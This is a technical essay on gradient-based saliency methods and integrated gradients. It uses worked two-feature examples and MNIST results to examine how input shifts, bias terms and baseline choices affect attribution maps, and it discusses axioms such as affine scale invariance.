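| f2 at (0, −1) | (2, −1) | (0, 1) |

The first feature received the whole attribution before the shift and receives nothing after it.

On MNIST, where every entry of m is −1, the shift subtracts the gradient from the map. When pixels are coded from 0 to 1, the black background scores zero, so only the digit can appear in the map. Coding them from −1 to 0 gives the fully white parts of the digit a score of zero and lets the background appear instead. The formula also holds for uneven shifts, so a checkerboard shift adds a checkerboard multiplied by the gradient, and Kindermans and colleagues saw this pattern in their heatmaps.

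A pixel's score stays the same only if its shift or its gradient is zero. The two-feature network has a gradient of (0, 0) at (0, 2), so gradient times input gives (0, 0) before and after the shift, and a test on that input alone would not reveal the failure.

### Where the score went

The attributions add up to 2 for f1 and to 1 for f2, although both networks output 3. The rest of the output comes from the bias. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give the general formula for a ReLU network:

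f(x) = ∇f(x)·x + Σₙ bₙ ∂f/∂bₙ.

The sum covers every bias in the network. Each term is a bias multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that bias.

The proof starts with a ReLU network that has no biases. Doubling the input doubles every pre-activation, and a ReLU turns a doubled pre-activation into a doubled output, so the final score doubles as well. The same is true of any positive factor k:

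f(kx) = k f(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k to 1 gives ∇f(x)·x = f(x). In such a network, gradient times input is complete, and it coincides with some of the propagation rules, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* notes. We can bring the biases back by treating each one as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so the result applies to it, and the extra inputs give the second part of the formula.

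In the two-feature network the neuron is active, so the output changes at the same rate as the bias and the bias contributes its full value:

| Network | First feature | Second feature | Bias | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| f2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The shift moved 1 unit of attribution from the inputs to the bias, and the changes in the two also cancel in larger networks. Let δ be the rate at which the class score changes with a first-layer neuron's pre-activation. Compensation lowers that neuron's bias by w·m, so its bias term falls by δ(w·m). These decreases add up to ∇f·m, because by the chain rule ∇f is the sum of δw over the first-layer neurons. The input attributions rise by the same total, and the bias terms of later layers don't change.

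The bias terms can account for most of a score. When Grabska-Barwińska gave an image of a gazelle to the image classifier ResNet-50, the score for "gazelle" was 18.3, but the gradient times input attributions added up to only 1.12. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* cites a finding that the bias part of a network's output classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly by itself, compared with 1% for guessing among the 100 classes. The bias part can do this because it depends on which ReLUs are on, which varies from image to image.

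### Does counting the biases repair the method?

Srinivas and Fleuret propose reporting the bias terms too. Their full-gradient representation consists of the input gradient and one term, bₙ ∂f/∂bₙ, for every bias. For the two-feature network, the gradient is (2, −1) before and after the shift, so it passes the shift test, but the bias term fails because it changes from 1 to 2. Including the bias terms therefore shows the transfer but does not undo it, and the bias term still does not belong to either feature.

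Convolutional layers add their biases at every position, so each bias term has a location in the image. Srinivas and Fleuret use this to make a saliency map, FullGrad, which adds the bias terms of all the convolutional layers to gradient times input. Before adding the maps, they take absolute values, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge it to the size of the image. For MNIST they left out the rescaling.

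A network with two pixels and a kernel one pixel wide shows what happens under the shift:

f1(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1).

With the same input and shift as before, the new bias is 2, both networks output 3 and the gradient is (1, 1).

| | f1 at (1, 0) | f2 at (0, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Bias terms | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Sum | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Sum of absolute values | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |

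The plain sum passes the constant-shift test because the bias adds to each position what the pixel's contribution loses. With a wider kernel, the loss is spread over several pixels while the gain stays at one position, so the totals match but the maps can differ. Taking absolute values makes the method fail even in this example, and the second pixel then scores higher than the first.

Srinivas and Fleuret had good reasons to take absolute values. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, FullGrad beat the other methods they tested at identifying important and unimportant pixels. It did worse when they kept the signs. Keeping the signs worked better in a different test, which used the map to choose which pixels to delete to turn an MNIST 8 into a 3. So the version that did best on their main benchmarks is not the one that comes closest to passing the shift test. In a dense first layer, like that of the MNIST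 perceptron, the bias terms have no position, so FullGrad cannot place them on the map.

They also prove that no saliency map can always satisfy both completeness and weak dependence. Weak dependence means that wherever the same linear formula describes the network, the map depends only on that formula and not on the exact input. A linear formula for D features has D + 1 numbers (D weights and a bias), but a map has only D. Some different formulas must therefore share a map, so the map cannot determine the output.

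A saliency method can pass the shift test without having weak dependence. PatternAttribution, whose scores add up to the output, passed for every shift that Kindermans and colleagues tried. It lacks weak dependence because its scores grow with the output. Srinivas and Fleuret, who call input invariance a stronger form of weak dependence, are therefore not justified in suggesting that failures like those in the shift test are unavoidable.

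Another proposal is to remove the biases. Grabska-Barwińska gradually reduced them to zero in two trained classifiers while retraining the weights. VGG-16 recovered its full performance, and ResNet-50 kept more than 99% of its performance. In the bias-free ResNet-50, the attributions for the gazelle added up to the full class score, now 20.2.

Removing the biases makes gradient times input complete, but the method still fails the shift test. Without its bias, the two-feature network is ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). At (1, 0), it outputs 2 and the attribution is (2, 0). The shift of (−1, −1) requires a compensating bias of 1. The output is still 2, but the attribution is now (0, 1), and the bias again accounts for the remaining 1.

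Completeness also did little to improve the maps. The best maps that Grabska-Barwińska could extract from ResNet-50 were no better when the network had no biases. In VGG-16, she got the best results by combining maps from the hidden layers, and *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* reports that adding gradient times input to the combination made the result worse.

### Black pixels always score zero

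Multiplying by the input causes problems even when the data isn't shifted. A pixel with the value 0 scores 0 whatever its gradient, and Smilkov and colleagues had already objected that nothing justifies excluding such pixels. In *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, Brocki and Chung (2020) showed how much this multiplication can hide in Rectified Gradients, a method that discards small signals during backpropagation and then multiplies the result by the input.

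Brocki and Chung took 4,000 photographs, put a black box on a random half of them, and trained a classifier to tell which ones had a box, which it did with 99.8% accuracy. In the saliency maps, every pixel inside the boxes scored exactly zero. When they removed the final multiplication by the input, the boxes stood out. A classifier could find a box by its edges and ignore the inside, so the zeros are not necessarily wrong. But the multiplication would have produced the same zeros even if only the inside had mattered.

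The same thing happened with photographs of faces. When used to explain the concept "eyeglasses", Rectified Gradients highlighted the skin around dark sunglasses instead of the lenses.

Rescaling the pixels only moves the problem to another shade. ImageNet classifiers often take pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 leaves black at 0, but subtracting 0.5 puts 0 at middle grey. Brocki and Chung found that Rectified Gradients then suppressed grey areas, including much of the plumage of great grey owls. Here, ordinary preprocessing caused the same failure as the constant shift in the test.

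One defence of the zero attributions is that the method measures each feature against an all-zero input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the all-zero vector among the common references and note that many gradient-based implementations use it. That reference makes sense for data such as word counts, where zero means that a word is absent. For pixels, the defence works only if there is a reason to treat the shade coded as zero as absence.

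Brocki and Chung recommend not multiplying by the input. For gradient times input, that leaves the raw gradient, which passes the shift test but is not complete. They acknowledge that multiplying by the input can make a map look less noisy when the object is bright. On MNIST with pixels encoded from 0 to 1, the multiplication does this by setting the background's attribution to zero, whether or not the network uses the background.

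### Planting a cat

If the shift ends up in the map, someone who chooses the shift can choose what the map shows. To make their cat shift, Kindermans and colleagues picked one MNIST image x, took a target map s from their drawing, and looked for a shift that would satisfy

(x + m) ⊙ ∇f1(x) = s.

Solving for m gives

m = s / ∇f1(x) − x,

with the division done entry by entry. In the two-feature network, suppose the target is (0, 1), so that the second feature gets all the attribution. Dividing by the gradient (2, −1) gives (0, −1), and subtracting the input (1, 0) gives m = (−1, −1). This is the shift from the earlier examples.

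The full shift would have left only the cat in the map. To keep the digit visible, they clipped every entry of m to between −0.3 and 0.3. Clipping the two-feature shift the same way gives (−0.3, −0.3). The shifted input is then (0.7, −0.3) and the attribution is (1.4, 0.3), which is part of the way from (2, 0) to (0, 1). Clipping limits the change in a pixel's score to 0.3 times the size of its gradient.

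The cat appeared in the heatmaps for gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with either a zero or a black baseline. It did not appear with PatternAttribution. The formula for m uses only gradient times input, so the attack also worked on methods it was not designed for. Kindermans and colleagues judged the result by eye and gave no measure of how closely the maps matched the drawing.

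The attack is also limited because the formula computes the shift for one image, but the shift applies to the whole dataset. For another image x′, the map changes by m ⊙ ∇f1(x′), which may not look like a cat if the gradient is different. Even with the same gradient, the resulting map can differ from the target. At (1, 1), the two-feature network also has a gradient of (2, −1), but the shift of (−1, −1) turns both the input and its attribution into (0, 0), while the target is (0, 1).

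An attacker can't change the score of a pixel whose gradient is zero, since that score is zero under any shift. This is probably a small obstacle on MNIST. Some pixels near the corners are black in every training image, so plain gradient descent never changes their first-layer weights. Those weights keep their random starting values, which usually give a nonzero gradient.

The attacker also needs to know the gradient and control both the encoding and the first-layer biases. A supplier who delivers a network and its preprocessing code has this knowledge and control, and checking the network's accuracy would not reveal the attack.

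A planted pattern can be less conspicuous than a cat, which is why Kindermans and colleagues worried more about audio and text. In the two-feature example, (0, 1) looks no less plausible than (2, 0).

Later attacks did not need to shift a dataset, and they also worked on methods that pass the shift test. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to single images that caused six methods, including raw gradients, Guided Backpropagation and PatternAttribution, to produce close to any map they chose. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) changed the network instead of the images. The worry about text and audio proved justified. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) describes such an attack on text. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations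 in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) distorted the heatmaps of audio deepfake detectors while keeping the predictions, and the altered audio scored well on automatic measures of sound quality.

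## Integrated gradients and the baselines that pass

Integrated gradients changes both factors in gradient times input. It replaces the pixel's value with its difference from a baseline, and the gradient at the picture with an average of gradients between the baseline and the picture. Whether the method passes the shift test depends on how the user picks the baseline.

### From the baseline to the input

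For a baseline x0, Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature i as

IGᵢ(f, x, x0) = (xᵢ − x0ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x0 + α(x − x0)) dα.

At α = 0 the network receives the baseline, at α = 1 it receives the picture, and in between it receives a blend of the two. With a black baseline, the picture brightens as α increases. The integral is the average gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the picture.

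Averaging the gradient along the path helps when a network's output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, although the output is higher than at x = 0. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the same flattening in Inception V4, an image classifier, where the score for the correct class climbs at small values of α and then barely changes.

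For any baseline x0, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x0). Software approximates the integral with an average over a finite number of steps, so the computed sum is only approximately f(x) − f(x0), and the size of the error shows whether there were enough steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5%, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

### When the shift cancels

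The compensated network satisfies f2(y) = f1(y − m) for every input y, so its gradient at y is the gradient of f1 at y − m. Suppose f2 receives the input x + m and the baseline x0 + m. The distance in the formula is

(x + m) − (x0 + m) = x − x0,

as it was for f1. A point on the new path is x0 + m + α(x − x0), and the gradient of f2 there equals the gradient of f1 at x0 + α(x − x0), which is the matching point on the old path. Both factors are the same, and therefore

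IG(f2, x + m, x0 + m) = IG(f1, x, x0).

This holds for every constant shift, uniform or not. It also holds for the finite approximation, as long as both runs use the same steps.

Kindermans and colleagues attribute the black baseline's success only to the first factor, the unchanged distance. The gradients along the path must also match, and they do because f2(y) = f1(y − m) holds for the blended pictures too.

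If the baseline for f2 is some other input b, the same substitution gives

IG(f2, x + m, b) = IG(f1, x, b − m).

So the map for f2 is always the same as the map f1 would produce from the baseline b − m. When integrated gradients fails the shift test, the two maps differ because they are equivalent to maps of the same network from two different baselines.

In the two-feature example, let both features originally run from 0 to 1. With the baseline (0, 0), f1 at (1, 0) gives the attribution (2, 0). The compensated network is ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 2) for the usual shift of (−1, −1) and also for a shift of (0, 1), since both change the weighted sum by −1. It gives these results:

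| Shift | Rule for the baseline | Input | Baseline | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−1, −1) | Zero | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | Smallest value over all features (black) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | Smallest value over all features (black) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |
| (0, 1) | Smallest value of each feature | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |

The neuron is active along all these paths, so the gradient is constant at (2, −1). Each input's attribution is therefore its difference from the baseline multiplied by its component of the gradient.

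A shift of (−1, −1) moves the data away from the zero baseline, which stays fixed. The black baseline moves with the data and restores the original attribution.

The shift of (0, 1) raises only the second feature, which now runs from 1 to 2. The smallest value over all features is still 0, so the black baseline doesn't move, and the second feature is 1 above it. The feature therefore gets a score of −1, even though it is at its minimum. Taking the minimum of each feature separately puts the baseline at (0, 1) and removes the spurious score.

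### The MNIST results

Kindermans and colleagues tried the zero baseline and the black baseline on their MNIST perceptron. Under the uniform shift of −1, the zero baseline gave different heatmaps for the two networks and the black baseline gave identical ones.

Before the shift, the two baselines are the same image. After it, zero means white, so by the formula above, the zero baseline's map for f2 is the map f1 would give with a completely white image as its baseline. With the zero baseline, the method therefore compares a seven with a black image before the shift and a white one after it.

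SmoothGrad did not alter these verdicts. Applied on top of integrated gradients, it passed with the black baseline and failed with the zero baseline.

Both baselines failed when the group added a checkerboard to every image, and the squares showed up in the heatmaps. A black baseline has the same value at every pixel, so it cannot match a shift that raises some pixels and leaves others unchanged. Suppose the checkerboard adds 1 on its light squares and 0 on its dark ones. The smallest value in the dataset is still 0, so the black and zero baselines are identical again. The map for f2 is then the map f1 would give with a baseline of −1 on the light squares, which is darker than any pixel f1 was trained on.

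That baseline may also lie outside the region that the training data cover. Sarpong and Commey point out that a straight path can begin there, where the network extrapolates and training has not constrained its gradients. Besides the added distance on the light squares, the checkerboard heatmap may therefore include gradients that are poor evidence of how the network handles digits.

### Which rules move the baseline

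A baseline rule passes if adding m to the data adds m to the baseline. In the table, "passes" means the two maps agree for every picture, and "fails" means they can differ, though they may still agree for some pictures, such as those where the gradient is zero along both paths. Kindermans and colleagues tested the first two rules. The other verdicts follow from the identity, provided that both networks use the same random draws when a rule involves randomness.

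| Rule for the baseline | Uniform shift | Non-uniform shift | Effect of the shift on the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Fails (tested) | Fails (tested) | None |
| One minimum for the whole dataset | Passes (tested) | Fails (tested) | Every pixel moves by the same amount |
| Minimum of each pixel | Passes (derived) | Passes (derived) | Each pixel moves by its own entry of m |
| Training mean of each pixel | Passes (derived) | Passes (derived) | Each pixel moves by its own entry of m |
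| Mean of the current image | Passes (derived) | Fails (derived) | Every pixel moves by the average of m |
| Blurred input | Passes (derived), if the blur handles the border properly | Fails (derived) | The baseline gains a blurred copy of m |
| Noise from a fixed range | Fails (derived) | Fails (derived) | None |
| Samples of training data | Passes (derived) | Passes (derived) | Every sample moves by m |

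All these verdicts assume that the user recalculates the baseline from the shifted data. Tan objects that it is unfair to shift the black baseline but not the zero baseline. This objection is about what the test should require, and it does not change the entries.

On MNIST, the black baseline could easily have been repaired by setting each baseline pixel to its minimum value across the training images. Every pixel is black in at least one training image, since even the central ones are black in the hollow middle of a zero. In the original encoding, this rule therefore gives the black image and the same heatmap as before. Under the checkerboard shift, it gives the black image plus the checkerboard, so the checkerboard cancels when the baseline is subtracted from the input. The cat shift would cancel for the same reason. The rule requires access to the training data, which someone with only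 the network and a picture lacks.

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so blurring x + m gives the blurred x plus the blurred m. The weights add up to 1, so a uniform m comes through unchanged. At the border, this is true only if the software repeats or mirrors the nearby pixels, because padding with zeros would darken or brighten the edge by an amount that depends on the code. If m is a checkerboard, blurring softens it, and the difference between the original and blurred checkerboards stays in the map.

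**Noise.** *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* defines one noise baseline as a random image within the valid pixel range. This baseline passes under the uniform shift if the range moves with the data, for example from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. The article's other noise baseline adds random numbers to the image being explained, so it shifts by m along with the image. But the article then clips values outside the valid range, which can make the baseline fail if the range hasn't also been shifted.

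*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) studies depression detection from EEG, the recording of electrical activity in the brain. It reports maps for 4,000 correctly classified recordings, made with a zero baseline and with Gaussian noise that had the mean and variance of the training data. Adding a constant to the data shifts the mean by that constant and doesn't change the variance, so this noise shifts with the data and changes the table's entry to a pass for uniform shifts. It would also pass for non-uniform shifts if the noise used a separate mean and variance for each input feature.

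The way the training mean is computed also affects which shifts the baseline can follow. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), the mean baseline has one value for each colour channel. It therefore follows the usual channel-by-channel preprocessing of colour images, but not a checkerboard shift, which varies between pixels in the same channel.

The same paper compared baselines on 500 ImageNet pictures using DiffID, a score for which higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with the channel mean and 0.304 with a blurred picture. Nobody shifted the data in this comparison, so it doesn't show that zero did worst because it fails the shift test. A baseline that follows the data perfectly can still be uninformative, and in Tan's results for an MNIST perceptron, zero did better than a baseline that would pass under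 a uniform shift. Tan replaced the pixels with positive attributions and measured how much less certain the network became. The average score was 0.272 for zero and 0.250 for the other baseline, a black one that used the minimum of each image.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion, with the mean state as the baseline. All three variables get little importance near the centre of the system's range, where the input is close to the mean, so this baseline can hide their influence there. The paper also warns that in high dimensions the mean may be a state that never occurs. The per-pixel mean of MNIST, for example, is a grey smudge that resembles no digit.

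Expected gradients averages over many baselines, often drawn from the training data, instead of relying on one. According to *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the software draws a baseline and a value of α together, computes the gradient at that one point and averages over many such draws. Each draw satisfies the identity if the sampled training picture includes the shift. Using different draws for f1 and f2 would add random differences to the test, as it does with SmoothGrad.

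*FRInGe* (2026) credits expected gradients with improving stability because it depends less on any one baseline. But averaging over baselines does not by itself make a method stable when the input encoding changes. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) mentions a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the maps from a black and a white baseline. If the program stores those baselines as fixed values of 0 and 1, the average fails under a uniform shift of −1, because 0 now represents white and 1 represents something brighter than white.

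The choice of starting value matters in the same way for the method in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The method builds each baseline by taking some features from the picture and the rest from a default input, then averages over many such mixtures. The features from the picture already include the shift, so the method passes if the default includes it too. It therefore passes with the mean of each pixel as the default, but fails with zero.

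### Rules that consult the network

The rules in the table use the data to set the baseline, but a rule can also use the network's output. Tan proposed the maximum entropy baseline, the input for which the network's class probabilities have the highest entropy. Since f2(x + m) = f1(x), shifting f1's maximum entropy baseline by m gives f2's, so the rule passes for every constant shift.

That argument assumes that the search finds the matching input both times. Tan finds the baseline by gradient ascent, whose result can depend on where it starts. A search that starts at zero for both networks starts at different pictures. It should start at s for f1 and at s + m for f2, and any limits on the pixel values should also shift by m. Tan also used a simpler baseline with the same value at every pixel. It passes only for uniform shifts, because adding a non-uniform shift, such as a checkerboard, to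 a grey image makes its pixel values unequal.

*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) classifies baselines by whether they vary with the image and whether they are random. These categories do not predict whether a baseline passes the shift test. A zero baseline and a "neutral" baseline, which lies on the boundary between two predicted classes, are both non-random and the same for every image. But the boundary of f2 is the boundary of f1 shifted by m, so a neutral baseline can move with the data, while a zero baseline stays at zero.

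Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the network's score at the baseline is near zero. This check can catch some bad baselines after the inputs are shifted. The score of f2 at zero equals the score of f1 at −m, which on MNIST is the white image, so the check flags the zero baseline only if f1 scores the white image well above zero for the class in question.

For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends the all-zero embedding as the baseline. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network, and the paper observes that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. This reason for choosing zero doesn't depend on what zero looks like, but it holds only for the encoding the network was trained with. If an engineer added m to every embedding and compensated in the next layer, the embeddings of unimportant words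 would cluster around m and, by the same reasoning, m would be the baseline to choose.

### Other paths

Integrated gradients is a path method. Path methods, as Lundstrom and colleagues define them, can follow any piecewise smooth curve from the baseline to the input. They multiply the gradient at each point on the curve by the rate at which the feature is changing there, and integrate. The proof also holds for these methods if the whole curve shifts by m, because the gradients and rates of change then stay the same.

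*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several methods that change the path. Guided IG selects points with low gradients. The two networks have the same gradients at matching points, so the path moves with the data if its baseline does. Blur-IG uses images blurred to different degrees. Like the blurred baseline, it passes for a uniform shift if the border is handled suitably, but fails for a checkerboard shift.

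The causal version of integrated gradients by Michiels and colleagues uses a separate model, trained on the data, to estimate how some input features affect others. That model must also be adjusted for the shift before the test, so that its predictions move by the corresponding entries of m and its gradients stay the same.

### Normalising the data first

Kindermans and colleagues observe that many of the failing methods would have passed if someone had normalised the data before computing the attribution, in a way that undid the shift. The simplest way is to subtract the training mean of each pixel. Write μ for the list of these means. The shift turns it into μ + m, and so

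(x + m) − (μ + m) = x − μ.

The two codes produce the same normalised input. Once the first-layer biases account for the normalisation, the two networks are also identical, so even gradient times input gives the same attributions for both and passes the test, as does any other saliency method.

Zero now stands for the mean image, so a program that uses zero as its default baseline is really using the training mean of each pixel. Suppose both features in the small example have a mean of ½. The input (1, 0) becomes (½, −½), and the network becomes

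ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1.5),

which still outputs 3. With a zero baseline, the attribution is (1, ½). If we first shift the data by (−1, −1) and then subtract the new mean of (−½, −½), we get the same input, the same network and the same attribution.

The black baseline had given (2, 0). Normalising makes the attributions in the two codes agree, but it also changes the baseline from black to the average image. On MNIST, this means an empty pixel can receive attribution. The hollow middle of a handwritten zero is darker than the average image there, so the map can show the network's response to the missing stroke. With a black baseline, those pixels would receive no attribution.

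For some data, the average is a better baseline than zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk from measurements including blood sugar. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar reading of zero would get an attribution of zero, even though it would be fatal. Subtracting the mean from the data first makes zero represent an average reading, so a dangerously low reading can receive a large attribution.

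Normalisation may also explain some of the good results reported for constant baselines. Haug and colleagues compared baselines on five tabular datasets and found that constant, blurred, Gaussian and expectation baselines (averages over training samples) often did well. They had standardised all continuous features to a mean of zero. For those features a constant baseline of zero is the training mean, so it is no surprise that it performed about as well as the expectation baseline.

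Normalising by subtracting one mean for the whole dataset removes a uniform shift, and subtracting one per colour channel removes a shift that is constant within each channel. Only subtracting a separate mean for each pixel removes a checkerboard shift. Tan's MNIST experiments used pixel values from −0.42 to 2.82, so a zero baseline in that code is a very dark grey image, about 13% of the way from black to white, rather than the black image or the per-pixel mean.

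The mean must come from the data the network currently receives. If an engineer shifts the data by m but keeps the old mean μ, the normalised input is x − μ + m, which still contains the shift. The shift also remains if someone adds it after normalising. And if the network subtracts the mean in its first layer, a saliency method applied to the raw pixels still uses a raw pixel value of zero as its zero baseline.

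Dividing by each pixel's standard deviation, as many pipelines do, also removes differences in scale. It does not remove the effect of nonlinear changes such as gamma correction, which brightens mid-greys but leaves black and white unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledged that normalisation would not be enough for every transformation, and called for research into references that are reliable without a separate fix for each case.

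## Whether the baseline should move with the data

The zero baseline is a black image in one MNIST encoding and a white image in the other. Integrated gradients compares the input image with its baseline, so one can object that the two heatmaps should differ because they describe different comparisons.

The two-feature network supports this objection, because each attribution is correct for its own baseline. In the original encoding, f1 rises from 1 at the zero baseline to 3 at (1, 0), and the attribution (2, 0) assigns that rise of 2 to the first feature. After the shift of (−1, −1), f2 rises from 2 at the zero baseline to 3 at the shifted input, and the attribution (0, 1) assigns that rise of 1 to the second feature. This second baseline corresponds to the input (1, 1) in the original encoding. Going from (1, 1) to (1, 0) changes only the second feature, so that feature should get all the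 credit.

### Moving the zero baseline too

Tan repeated the shift test on MNIST with a uniform shift of 0.5. As in the original experiment, the black baseline gave matching maps and the zero baseline did not. Tan called the test unfair because the black baseline moves with the input while the zero baseline stays fixed. Adding 0.5 to the zero baseline as well restored the original map, because integrated gradients gives the same map whenever the input, the baseline and the network all shift together.

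I think the charge of unfairness is only partly right. Kindermans and colleagues treated the two baselines alike by applying each rule separately to each network's data. "Use the smallest pixel value" selects the same image in both encodings, but "use zero" does not. Tan's version replaces the zero rule with one that uses whatever image zero represented in the original encoding. For f2, that baseline is 0.5 at every pixel, so it is no longer a zero baseline. The result shows that the integrated gradients formula is not at fault, but the zero rule still fails the constant-shift test.

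The replacement rule also requires choosing which encoding counts as the original. If the engineer had started with pixels from −1 to 0 and shifted them to run from 0 to 1, zero would have meant white at the start, and moving the baseline would have kept it white. The maps would again agree with each other, but they would differ from the maps made with a black baseline.

### Affine scale invariance

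Under an older axiom, the baseline moves with the data by definition. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) studies how to divide a change in a known function's value among its variables. Its example is a firm whose spending is the product of the amount it buys abroad, the foreign price and the exchange rate. The task is to determine how much of a rise in spending from one quarter to the next is due to each of the three. The earlier quarter is the baseline. Its values are facts about the firm, so anyone who converts this quarter's price from dollars to cents will convert last quarter's price too.

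Affine scale invariance requires that such a conversion leave the attributions alone. Let T convert one variable to new units by multiplying it by c and adding d, and let g be the function rewritten to accept the new units, so that g(T(x)) = f(x). The axiom is

A(f, x, x0) = A(g, T(x), T(x0)).

Temperature is the standard example. Suppose a model predicts electricity demand as 2 units per degree Celsius plus a constant, the reading is 20 °C and the baseline is 10 °C. The temperature's attribution is 2 × 10 = 20. In Fahrenheit, the reading is 68, the baseline is 50 and the slope is 2/1.8, so the attribution is 18 × 2/1.8, again 20. A baseline of zero on each scale would give 40 in Celsius and about 75.6 in Fahrenheit, because 0 °F is about −18 °C.

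Sun and Sundararajan prove that every affine path method satisfies the axiom. Such a method starts from one template path γ, which runs from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1) without any coordinate ever decreasing. For a given baseline and input, it stretches the template so that feature i follows

x0ᵢ + (xᵢ − x0ᵢ) γᵢ(t)

as t goes from 0 to 1. The attribution is the integral

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − x0ᵢ) γᵢ′(t) dt,

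with the derivative of f taken at each point of the path. Integrated gradients uses the simplest template, γᵢ(t) = t.

The proof follows what happens when feature j changes units:

1. The distance from baseline to input becomes (cxⱼ + d) − (cx0ⱼ + d) = c(xⱼ − x0ⱼ). The d cancels.
2. Each point on the new path is the old point in new units, because c·x0ⱼ + d + c(xⱼ − x0ⱼ)γⱼ(t) is c times the old value plus d. So g has the same value there as f had at the old point.
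3. By the chain rule, the derivative of g with respect to feature j is 1/c times the derivative of f.

The distance grows by a factor of c and the derivative shrinks by the same factor, so feature j keeps its attribution. For the other features, neither the distance nor the derivative changes. A weighted average of affine path methods also satisfies the axiom, since every term in the average stays the same.

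The constant shift comes from setting c = 1 and converting the pixels one at a time, using each pixel's entry of m as its d. After the last pixel, g is the compensated network f2. The axiom therefore covers the earlier result that integrated gradients gives the same map when the baseline moves with the data. Sun and Sundararajan state the axiom only for positive c and d, but it also applies to the MNIST shift of −1, because the equation also holds from right to left, where it subtracts d.

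They also consider a shortcut that takes the attribution from zero to the final values and subtracts the attribution from zero to the initial values. They reject it partly because it fails affine scale invariance. Its result depends on how the function behaves between zero and the data, and changing the zero point of a scale changes which values lie in between.

### The cross-shaped shift

Tan also shifted the images by adding 0.5 to the pixels on a cross. This time, shifting the zero baseline by the same cross did not restore the original map. Tan took this as a sign that a non-uniform shift creates an entirely new model, and that shifting the baseline cannot recover its explanations. This interpretation contradicts the proof above, which allows a different d for each pixel, so the maps must differ for some other reason.

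If the biases had cancelled the cross exactly and the baseline had moved by the same cross, Tan's maps would have matched. The network may have been convolutional. Its channel biases could then have cancelled the uniform shift almost everywhere but not the cross, which would produce this pattern of results. This is only a guess, because Tan trained both fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and does not specify which one the maps come from. The paper also describes shifting the inputs and the first-layer parameters by "the same linear offset", whereas each bias needs its own correction, w·m. But if Tan had literally done this, it would normally have spoiled the uniform result as well.

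### What singles out integrated gradients

Many path methods satisfy affine scale invariance, since any path template produces a method that does. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that, among methods that follow a single monotone path, adding one more axiom leaves only integrated gradients. On a monotone path, each feature moves in only one direction between the baseline and the input.

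The further axiom, symmetry preservation, requires two features to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the model's output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. This is not enough to single out integrated gradients among path methods, although Sundararajan and colleagues had claimed it was. The axiom applies only when the values match, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recount that Lerma and Lucas found other methods that take the straight path in those cases and a different path in the rest.

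Affine scale invariance closes this gap. If every feature differs from its baseline value, we can choose units in which the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones. The method must give the same attributions in these units, so all its paths are rescaled copies of the path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1). On that path, all features start at the same value and end at the same value, so symmetry preservation applies to every pair. The features must therefore stay equal along the whole path, which makes it a straight line.

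The restriction to a single path matters because the Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over paths that change one feature at a time, differs from integrated gradients but also satisfies both axioms.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state affine scale invariance more broadly than Sun and Sundararajan, for any d and any nonzero c. With c = −1 and d = 1, a pixel value p becomes 1 − p, so their version covers photographic negatives. Integrated gradients gives a picture and its negative the same attributions if the baseline is also inverted and the network is rewritten to match.

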